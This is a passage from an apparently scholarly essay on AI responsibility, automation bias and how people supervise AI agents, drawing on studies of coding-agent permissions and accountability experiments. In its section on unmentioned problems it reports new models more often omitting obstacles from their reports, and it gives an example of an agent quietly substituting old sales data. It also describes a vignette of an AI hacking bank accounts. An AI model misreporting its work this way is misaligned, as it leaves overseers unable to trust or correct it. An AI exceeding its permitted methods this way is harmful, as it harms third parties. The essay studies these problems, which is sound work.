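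Tibebu and Shemtaga's preferred solution is to assign responsibility to coalitions as well as to individuals. In the hospital, the doctor and the two systems might have 0.19 each, with the remaining 0.43 belonging to all three together. They leave the details to a later paper, but suggest two mathematical tools. The Shapley value divides a joint result among individuals by averaging what each adds to every possible group. For three members in identical positions, it would give each a third, which exceeds the cap of 0.19. The Choquet capacity can keep individual shares within the cap by leaving the 0.43 with the group, but the injured patient would then have to claim nearly half of what she is owed from a group that has no money of its own.

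The proposal leads back to the dispute over group agency. *Uncovering the gap* argues that responsibility gaps in AI reduce either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether collectives can be responsible. *Human-Algorithm-Hybrids as (Quasi-)Organisations?* takes the second approach and asks whether institutions should centralise or distribute accountability for such groups. Centralising it would help the patient because she would know where to go.

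### Too many responsible people

Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) reaches almost the opposite conclusion from the sceptics, arguing that when AI causes harm, the problem is usually that too many people are responsible. The argument rests on strict moral answerability, which Baum and colleagues apply to people who deploy AI agents. Kiener applies it to everyone who caused or contributed to the kind of harm they had an obligation to guard against.

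Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver, through bad luck, runs over and kills a child. It would be appalling if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this with John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on does not disappear. Someone who doesn't take his children to the beach today still has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver had a duty to guard against accidents, and now that one has happened, the next best thing he can do includes answering to the parents. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof.

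With AI, many people may be in the driver's position. Suppose Carol designs a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for all of it, quoting Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility is "not to be cut up, like a pie". A smaller contribution may weaken someone's obligation to answer, but does not remove it.

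This removes the sum that the theorem depends on, because holding the doctor answerable doesn't make the developer any less answerable. Neither needs to have predicted the harm to be answerable for it, and people outside the loop can be answerable too.

Kiener's account also has gaps. Kiener sets aside omissions, although much bad supervision consists of doing nothing. Uber's supervisors rarely reviewed the videos of their drivers, and whether that "contributed" to Herzberg's death depends on one's theory of causation. Sceptics can also say that explanations do not replace blame. Kiener replies that once we have a fair system for making people answer, it is unclear what else we would need blame for, except where their answers reveal a fault. That may be too optimistic, because Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the prospect of blame makes people careful, and whether having to explain themselves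 would make them equally careful is an empirical question.

An abundance of responsibility also creates a practical dilemma, which Kiener acknowledges. Nobody can question every engineer, tester, regulator and user, but picking out a few of them seems arbitrary and unjust. One solution is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility, so that others can hold that person answerable without treating them unfairly. Nyholm and Lang similarly propose that the parties involved in opaque medical AI voluntarily accept some responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault. However, the company with the most to explain may be especially reluctant to volunteer.

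### When one party must pay for everything

Joint and several liability deals with this without depending on volunteers. A person who suffers a single, indivisible harm can claim all of her compensation from any one of the parties liable for it, and that party can then usually seek contributions from the others. Suppose the hospital, the developer of the diagnostic system and the developer of the treatment system are all liable for an injury that cost a patient £100,000. If each owed only its own 19 percent, she would receive £57,000 and nobody would owe her the remaining £43,000. Under joint and several liability, she can recover the full amount from the hospital.

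Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this rule in support of completeness because it leaves no part of a harm unassigned. But it does so by making each party liable for the whole harm, however likely that party thought the injury was. The rule is therefore a better argument against their second axiom than for completeness, their fourth. It separates what the parties owe the patient from what they owe one another, and only what they owe one another has to be divided into shares.

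It also eases Kiener's dilemma. The patient does not have to sue every party, and singling out the hospital is less unfair if the hospital can recover money from the others. But if the developer has gone bankrupt, the hospital may have to pay the developer's share. The rule applies only to parties who are already liable, so it cannot help if a court finds nobody negligent and the law imposes no strict liability. As with no-fault insurance, the patient receives compensation without an explanation of what happened.

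A similar rule for explanations would let her question any of the answerable parties, which would then have to get any missing information from the others. If she asked the hospital about the treatment system, it would have to get the answer from the developer rather than send her there, so its contract would need to give it access to the developer's records.

### Parks's third condition without shares

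Parks requires that the people affected can hold someone to account. He does not require that everyone's shares of responsibility add up to 1, or that the person held to account predicted the harm. The theorem would therefore not rule out meeting his condition, even if its proof were sound. A highly autonomous team can have a channel for accountability if, for example, the hospital agrees beforehand to answer for whatever its AI systems do.

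The sceptics are nevertheless right that autonomy can make the answers worse. Kiener accepts that when the facts are clear and the driver was not at fault, the driver may only need to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. If the doctor, the hospital and both developers all say this about a system that none of them understands, they meet Kiener's conditions for answerability, but the patient still has no explanation. Their answers would have failed in their purpose, which is to explain the harm and help repair it.

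A company might respond by appointing an "AI accountability officer" who can neither read the system's records nor switch it off. Tibebu and Shemtaga reject this kind of solution because it assigns responsibility to someone who did not affect the outcome and could not have foreseen it. Parks should agree with them on this point. The officer could apologise to the patient, but she could not find out why the system recommended the wrong dose or stop it from recommending the same dose to someone else.

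## Whether people stay attentive when they supervise capable AI

An accountability officer who could read the system's records and switch it off would still have to notice that something was wrong. Parks makes human attentiveness a condition of genuine shared autonomy, and the human-direction view also relies on it wherever supervisors are supposed to catch errors as they happen. Staying attentive is harder with better AI, because people have to keep watching a system that is nearly always right.

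### Why attention fades

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator must still take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents and argues that supervising them wears down the abilities people need to supervise them.

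People who supervise capable AI stop paying attention partly because errors are rare. Suppose a coding agent asks a developer for permission 200 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. She will see a dangerous request about once in a working week. If she approves everything unread, she will be right 99.9 percent of the time and can go days without a bad result to correct her. She would keep reading the requests if the agent failed one time in ten. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, therefore think that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

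Watching also gives people little to do. A programmer has to think to write code herself, but an agent keeps writing even when she isn't thinking. One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked, much as the driver in Tempe streamed a television show.

People may not check an AI system's output if checking takes too much work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

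Lack of practice weakens supervision more slowly. Another interviewee said their coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Someone in that position might eventually read a faulty program attentively and still miss the fault.

### Following bad advice and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) illustrates commission with a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues. An automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 percent of the pilots using it did so, compared with 25 percent of those using a traditional checklist. A pilot makes an error of omission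 if they let the aircraft drift from its planned altitude because the autopilot sounds no alert, even though the altimeter clearly shows the drift.

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one of them, 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI system's suggestions. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from about 80 percent to 20 percent among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82 percent to 46 percent among the most experienced. The less experienced were more likely to accept a risk category that was too high, but errors of omission were similar at every level of experience. Another study in the review found that people had more trouble spotting what an AI system had missed than spotting its false alarms, which makes sense because a false alarm shows people where to look.

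The tracing condition for meaningful human control requires someone who understands the system. These results suggest that such a person will be better at rejecting the system's bad advice than at noticing what it has missed.

Romeo and Conti's review cannot be used to estimate how common automation bias is, because they searched for studies of over-reliance and a single study of aircraft identification supplied 9,000 of the participants. Three of the 35 studies found no general deference to AI, and their participants mostly followed advice that agreed with what they already believed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine recruited online workers with no stake in the answers. Careful professionals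 therefore probably defer to a machine less often than laboratory figures suggest, though the radiologists were reading the kind of image they read at work and still followed the machine's wrong advice.

Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish two attitudes that can produce the same error. In weak automation bias, which they compare to negligence, the operator never looks at easily available evidence. In strong automation bias, she sees the evidence and follows the machine anyway, and they object that this displaces her own judgement. Parks finds the strong form more troubling, because a person can notice what matters and still defer.

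### Explanations that help and mislead

If people defer to a system because they cannot see how it reached its answer, an explanation should help. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 people, who judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000 and could revise their answers after seeing an AI system's recommendation. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the recommendation. The researchers tampered with the system's inputs so that it was right only half the time.

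On average, people abandoned a correct answer for the system's wrong one about once in the 12 tasks, and corrected a mistake of their own 0.6 times. Matschak and colleagues then modelled how the wrong switches related to how transparent people found the system. Transparency had three effects, of which the first reduced wrong switches and the other two increased them:

- people who found the system more transparent were directly less likely to follow its errors (−0.255);
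- they also thought it more competent, and so followed it more (0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211);
- they also held it more responsible for the result, and so followed it more (0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217).

The sum is −0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173, so on balance greater transparency went with more wrong switches.

This is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems. The researchers randomised only who saw the explanations, and these raised perceived transparency slightly (0.192). Multiplying the two figures gives an effect of about 0.03, close to zero. People also rated their trust after finishing the tasks, so some may have trusted the system more because they had already followed it. The safer conclusion is that explanations did not make people noticeably better at rejecting bad advice. Romeo and Conti similarly find that explanations often make a system more acceptable to its users without making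 their decisions more accurate.

The readable records that Baum and colleagues require are still necessary, but a clear account of a bad decision can also persuade the person meant to check the decision that it was sound.

### How people supervise coding agents

The most detailed figures on how people supervise AI at work come from software development, many of them from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

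Planting a dangerous request is a better test of attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. An automated classifier that blocks commands that look destructive or irreversible stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that the classifier let through, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6 percent.

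Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people, and those who got through many requests may have been hastier to begin with. Anthropic published the results to support making the classifier the default reviewer. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so developers protecting their own work would probably do better, but they would have to do several times better to match the classifier.

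This is a good reason to hand routine approval to a machine if we judge by performance, as the engineers do. But it is a problem for any account that treats a click on "approve" as human control. Yao, for instance, proposes that courts ask whether the user confirmed a risky step, but a confirmation from someone who has already clicked through 50 requests is poor evidence that they made a decision.

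Developers rate their own attentiveness more favorably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions.

| What practitioners reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Interrupting, redirecting or stopping the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
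| Checking the result once the agent has finished | 52.3% |
| Reading requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skimming requests | 33.6% |
| Having become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approving by default | 20.6% |

Many people stop reviewing requests altogether. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or set Claude Code to run shell commands without approval, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Of those 105, 80 involved automatic approval. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, such as a routine-looking command that ran a script whose contents the user could not see. The study collected only failures, so it cannot measure how often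 automatic approval goes wrong.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that, as they gain experience, users move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

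That is plausible, but people do not necessarily interrupt because they have caught a mistake. Their most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). People who give up on the tool also never reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have supervised differently from the start. On Anthropic's platform for other companies' software, humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, where mistakes may be harder to spot.

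Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 36 programmers worked with an agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes code with a defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence. A supervisor can therefore feel vigilant and look busy without examining the faulty part of the work.

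### When the agent does not mention a problem

If people look more closely mainly when something visibly fails, their supervision depends heavily on what the agent tells them. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. The system that people are meant to supervise therefore partly directs their attention.

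People can't supervise an agent well if it leaves problems out of its reports. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) compares the two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. A model can therefore behave better overall and still be harder to supervise. OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

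Suppose an agent cannot find last month's sales figures, uses the previous month's instead, and delivers a tidy report. Its user could read every word without finding the problem. Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. The user in this example can intervene but has no sign that she needs to.

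Mitchell and colleagues worry that training could make this worse. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, tired users who approve confident summaries will teach future models to write more summaries like these. They present this as a risk, without evidence that it has happened. This risk would be a reason to audit human approvals before training on them.

### A thousand targets in a day

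The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how much work large-scale AI-assisted targeting can create for human reviewers. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because staff work in parallel. Fifty teams sharing the work equally would have had about 72 minutes per target.

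One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told The Next Web that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

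Israeli analysts in Gaza reportedly sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target that an AI system had proposed. Jovchevski and colleagues would attribute the resulting deaths to automation bias only if evidence against the target was available and the analysts had a reasonable chance to check it. The public record therefore doesn't establish that automation bias caused the deaths. If analysts had no time to verify a target, Jovchevski and colleagues argue, the deaths come from wrongful use of the system, not from automation bias, which moves the blame from the analyst to whoever set the pace.

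If the reports of ignored warnings are correct, somebody at Minab did notice the problem, so the failure was not one of attention. Noticing was not enough, as with the nurse who could not change a dose. Amodei's point that a human decides does not settle the matter, because it covers only who made the final decision, not what that person knew or how long they had.

### Friction, fewer reviews and rotation

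One remedy is to make approval deliberately harder. Jovchevski and colleagues propose doing this with reflection machines, which ask operators questions about their decisions, and defeaters, which present reasons to doubt the system's recommendation. Their argument is philosophical. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment on a related idea, in which 199 people chose substitute ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, wait for its answer, or ask for it. They followed fewer wrong recommendations than people who only received explanations, but they liked and trusted the system less. Deciding first can also cause errors of its own. In another study, some doctors held on to their initial diagnosis too firmly, while others became too relaxed once the AI had agreed with them.

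If every step had friction, people would soon click through it by habit. Attackers could exploit that habit, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down. A company should therefore save friction for the few decisions that people can judge well. Claude Code's users reject only 3 percent of individual requests but 39 percent of the plans it shows them before starting work. Many of those rejections probably reflect the user's preferences rather than any danger, but users know their preferences better than any classifier does.

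*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the case for fewer reviews with a model of a reviewer who tires. Its reasoning comes down to a product:

share of dangerous actions stopped = share sent to the reviewer × share of those the reviewer catches

Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison. Late in a long session, a reviewer who sees every action stops 5 percent of the dangerous ones. If a filter sent her only half of the dangerous actions, but so few requests overall that she stayed as alert as at the start, she would stop 17 percent of the dangerous actions she saw, or 8.5 percent of the total. Asking her less often is safer in this example, although neither result is good enough to rely on.

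But reducing the number of reviews does not guarantee an improvement. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, a second let an AI model decide, and a third first chose a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

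The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but this group's rate of blocking overreach was 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who reviewed everything. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Of the 245 overreaching actions they faced, 148 went ahead, 133 of them because a person approved them.

Baum and colleagues want people to settle an agent's priorities in advance. Most of these participants settled very little, which casts some doubt on that proposal, although a normative agenda would contain more than four one-word rules. In Yan's study, people who judged every action blocked about as much overreach as the AI model did. But they had only 18 requests to consider, and they had to judge whether an everyday action matched what they had asked for, which is easier for most people than judging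 a shell command.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest further measures from other fields, including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and planted errors. Planted errors most directly address the rarity of real ones. If a company planted one in every 50 requests, the developer who makes 200 decisions a day would see four errors a day instead of one a week, and her employer would learn when she had stopped reading. But planting errors is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and people may learn to catch the planted errors and little else. Rotation and breaks are sensible precautions against fatigue, but none of the experiments on agents described here tested them.

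### Vigilance and attentiveness

These experiments count how often people catch a dangerous command, a wrong diagnosis or a mistaken price, whereas Parks uses "attentiveness" to mean attention to the particular people affected. A developer who reads every command may stop the one that would delete a customer database, yet never think about the customers. A nurse may dismiss a dozen routine alerts because she is watching a patient who seems more confused than yesterday. The developer would do better on a vigilance test, but the nurse is closer to being attentive in Parks's sense.

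Vigilance still matters to Parks's argument. If a supervisor learns about the people affected only through an agent's requests, she cannot notice anything about them without reading those requests. Low catch rates are therefore evidence that such teams lack attentiveness, though high rates would not show that they have it. Many arrangements with a human "in the loop" would fail Parks's test, although this doesn't refute his argument. The classifier's results also weaken one reason for requiring a human to do the noticing, at least where the danger is as recognisable as a destructive command.

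The remedies can work against each other. Rotation may keep supervisors alert, but a therapist who moves to a new child every week will not learn that a particular child looks away when frightened. For Parks's purposes, a slightly tired therapist who knows the child may be better than a fresh one who does not.

Researchers could measure attentiveness more directly by planting different test cases. In the research group example, an experimenter could send the professor's agent a meeting request from a struggling student, worded like any other but preceded by messages that hint at her trouble. Declining it would break no rule, and a classifier for dangerous commands would not flag it. The experimenter would then record whether the professor stopped the agent from declining, and whether she did so more often when she knew the student.

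## Whether being held to account makes people supervise better

The professor might read her agent's messages more carefully if she knew that a colleague would later ask her about the students it turned away. She has to know this beforehand, because a colleague who turns up only after a student has left can blame her but cannot change how closely she read. Researchers have mostly studied blame and attention separately, and people who readily accept blame afterwards did not necessarily pay more attention at the time.

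### Expecting to explain a decision

*Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, showed that it matters when people learn they will be held to account. Participants read the evidence in a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Normally, the evidence they read first influenced them most. This effect disappeared when they learned before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but not when they learned it afterwards. Accountability therefore seems to have changed how people took in the evidence, not how hard they thought about it later.

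The effect of accountability also depends on whether people know what their audience thinks. In *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983), Tetlock asked people for their views on political questions that they expected to discuss with someone. Those who knew that person's politics shifted their stated views toward that person's, while those who didn't know considered more sides of each question. So a supervisor who answers to a manager known to want quick approvals may approve faster. A supervisor who knows only that an auditor will ask for her reasons has to prepare for objections to both approving and refusing.

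### Students, pilots and officials

People who work with automated aids could supervise them much better. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flight task, half of them with an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.2. In another six cases the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.9 times on average, although they knew that their gauges were always right and the aid was not. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall than students without it, so removing the aid would not have improved their performance.

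In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias, making fewer errors of both omission and commission. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task. Those whose aid was right 60 percent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 percent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. The result is only suggestive because each condition had so few students.

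Professionals responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable for their performance in a flight simulator and found no significant effect. Pilots are already accountable for their aircraft at work, so the experimenters' instructions may have added little. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, by Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), also found less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. Feeling accountable may have made these people more careful, or careful people may be more likely to feel accountable.

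Officials may also err by following an algorithm mainly when it confirms what they already believe. In a 2023 paper, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found this pattern among 904 Dutch participants, who relied more on advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. They did not find it among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That could be an effect of public accountability, but they had not tested civil servants before the scandal.

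In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a more direct test. They repeat the experiment but tell a randomly chosen group of participants beforehand that they will be accountable for their decisions. Their conference abstract describes the design but gives no results.

A larger project may show which part of accountability matters. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, registered two experiments with about 400 people each, who forecast demand for products with or without an AI tool. In the first, either the participant or a separate team answers for the tool's errors. The second separates liability (who bears the blame), auditability (whether anyone monitors performance) and contestability (whether users can challenge the tool's output). The main measure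 is

weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (AI forecast − first forecast)

If someone first forecasts sales of 100, sees that the AI forecasts 140 and settles on 130, the weight given to the AI's forecast is 30/40, or 0.75. The registry entry, last updated in April 2026, contains no results, and the experiments are due to run until December 2027.

Dharanikota and Ilango measure both the accuracy of forecasts and the weight people give to advice. When the results arrive, accuracy will be more informative, because someone afraid of blame might ignore good advice as well as bad. The study's version of contestability is narrower than what Parks requires, because it lets the user challenge the tool but gives no such power to the people a decision affects.

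### Making the user pay

The law can also encourage people to check an AI system's advice by making them pay when the advice causes harm. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models how a court or legislature should divide the cost of that harm between the user and the manufacturer.

Suppose a doctor buys software that predicts whether a patient has a disease. If the prediction is positive, she can make an effort to find out whether treatment would help this particular patient. If she learns that it would not, she does not treat, which also protects the patient if the prediction was wrong. Otherwise she treats. The value to society of a thorough check is then

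(1 − q) × (1 − v) × c

where q is the probability that the software is right, v is the probability that treatment would help if the patient had the disease, and c is the harm from treating someone who does not have it. The doctor sees a different value:

α × (1 − p) × (1 − v) × c

Here α is the share of the harm the doctor would have to pay for, and p is how accurate she believes the software to be. If the software is right 90 percent of the time, v is 0.5 and c is £100,000, a thorough check is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × £100,000 = £5,000. A doctor who bears full liability and knows the true accuracy also values the check at £5,000, so she puts in the right amount of effort. If she had to pay for only half of the harm, she would value it at £2,500 and check too little.

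Making the user fully liable also gives the manufacturer the right incentive to improve accuracy. In the model, the manufacturer is a monopolist that charges as much as the user, a doctor, is willing to pay, and she will pay more for software that saves her from liability. The manufacturer therefore gains exactly as much as society does from every improvement in accuracy, so Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that the user should bear all of the liability if she judges the software correctly.

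Now suppose she believes that the software is right 98 percent of the time. Even with full liability, a thorough check seems worth only £1,000 to her, because she does not expect to need it. The manufacturer also responds to the accuracy she perceives, so it will spend too much on accuracy if her confidence rises faster than the software improves, and too little if her confidence rises more slowly. Making the manufacturer pay for part of the harm can then reduce the total cost to society, but only under certain conditions, and her overestimating the software is not enough by itself.

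Sharing liability with the manufacturer also directly weakens the doctor's reason to check, because she bears a smaller share. In the model, she will check more only if the manufacturer responds by selling less accurate software, and the drop in accuracy is large enough to outweigh this effect. Shared liability may still be good policy because it corrects the manufacturer's behavior, even if it makes users less careful.

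Overconfidence matters most when the software is very good. If a user believes that a system with 90 percent accuracy is right 90.9 percent of the time, the value she sees in checking falls by 9 percent. If she makes the same error of 0.9 percentage points about a system with 99 percent accuracy, that value falls by 90 percent, because she thinks the system fails once in 1,000 cases when it fails once in 100. The threat of liability is therefore a poor remedy for overconfidence in a very reliable system.

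Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, likewise find that sharing liability can be justified when users are inattentive. In both models, the user is one person who buys the system, checks its output and pays for mistakes. In a hospital or a bank, the employer usually buys the system and pays for mistakes, while an employee does the checking. The employer's liability then affects the employee's attention only if the employer acts on it, such as by reviewing her work or giving her more time. Uber, for example, had a strong financial reason to avoid killing someone, yet its supervisors rarely looked at the videos of their drivers.

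### Who people blame afterwards

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people held a human more responsible for a mistake when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another human. In four studies, participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loan applications, without learning which member had caused it. They then divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (the teammate) to 100 (the human employee, who in some versions was the participant).

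| Study | People | Who the employee was | The mistake | Score with an AI teammate | Score with a human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | The participant | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Someone else | Falsified financial information | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2, minor harm | | Someone else | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
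| 3 | 296 | The participant | Loans that clients could not repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4, observer | 601 in both versions | Someone else | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4, participant | | The participant | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The paper's summary gives a difference of 14.2 points for serious harm in the second study, based on a first score of 65.6. The main text gives that score as 64.6, which would make the difference 13.2 points. The main text's figure fits the paper's estimate of 12.15 points for the whole study, so the true range is probably 7 to 13 points.

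The midpoint of the scale, 50, means equal responsibility. In the first study, participants with an AI teammate scored slightly below 50, assigning themselves just under half of the responsibility. Participants with a human colleague put more of it on the colleague, so people in that study shifted less blame onto an AI system than onto a person. In the later studies, people with an AI teammate assigned more than half of the responsibility to the human, even when they were that human.

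Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy, meaning how free each team member seemed to decide independently. In the second study, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.15 points. They found no evidence that feeling threatened by AI, or seeing less of a mind in it, explained the effect. Their explanation is tentative because they did not vary autonomy experimentally. They also did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses in advance (preregistration). The same pattern appeared in all four studies, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but all four used invented stories about bank loans.

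The scale also made participants split responsibility between the human and the AI system, with no option to blame the bank or the company that built the system. A participant who thought that software cannot be morally responsible had good reason to move the slider towards the human, even without believing that the employee deserved blame.

Other experiments suggest that people make this assumption mainly when they don't know who did what. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people, based on stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

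Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had participants rate each party separately. In their story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. When the system chose the method, participants rated its blame at 74 out of 100 and the user's at 50. When the user told it to hack the accounts, the ratings were 47 for the system and 87 for the user. When the story included a developer, participants saw the developer as an important cause and the user as less of a cause. These fairly sensible judgements suggest that an employee who works with AI is most at risk of unfair blame when nobody has recorded what each party did, or when the developer is left out of the account.

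These experiments measured where people place blame after an error, and none of them asked participants to supervise anything. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements of blame may not predict whether people report mistakes, apologise or compensate anyone. An employee who would accept 59 percent of the responsibility for a bad loan may have checked it no more carefully than one who would accept 48 percent.

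### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares human operators who take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operators protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Investigators later learned that managers had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters and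 told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped warning of a stall. Whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so lowering it, which was correct, seemed to cause the stall. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

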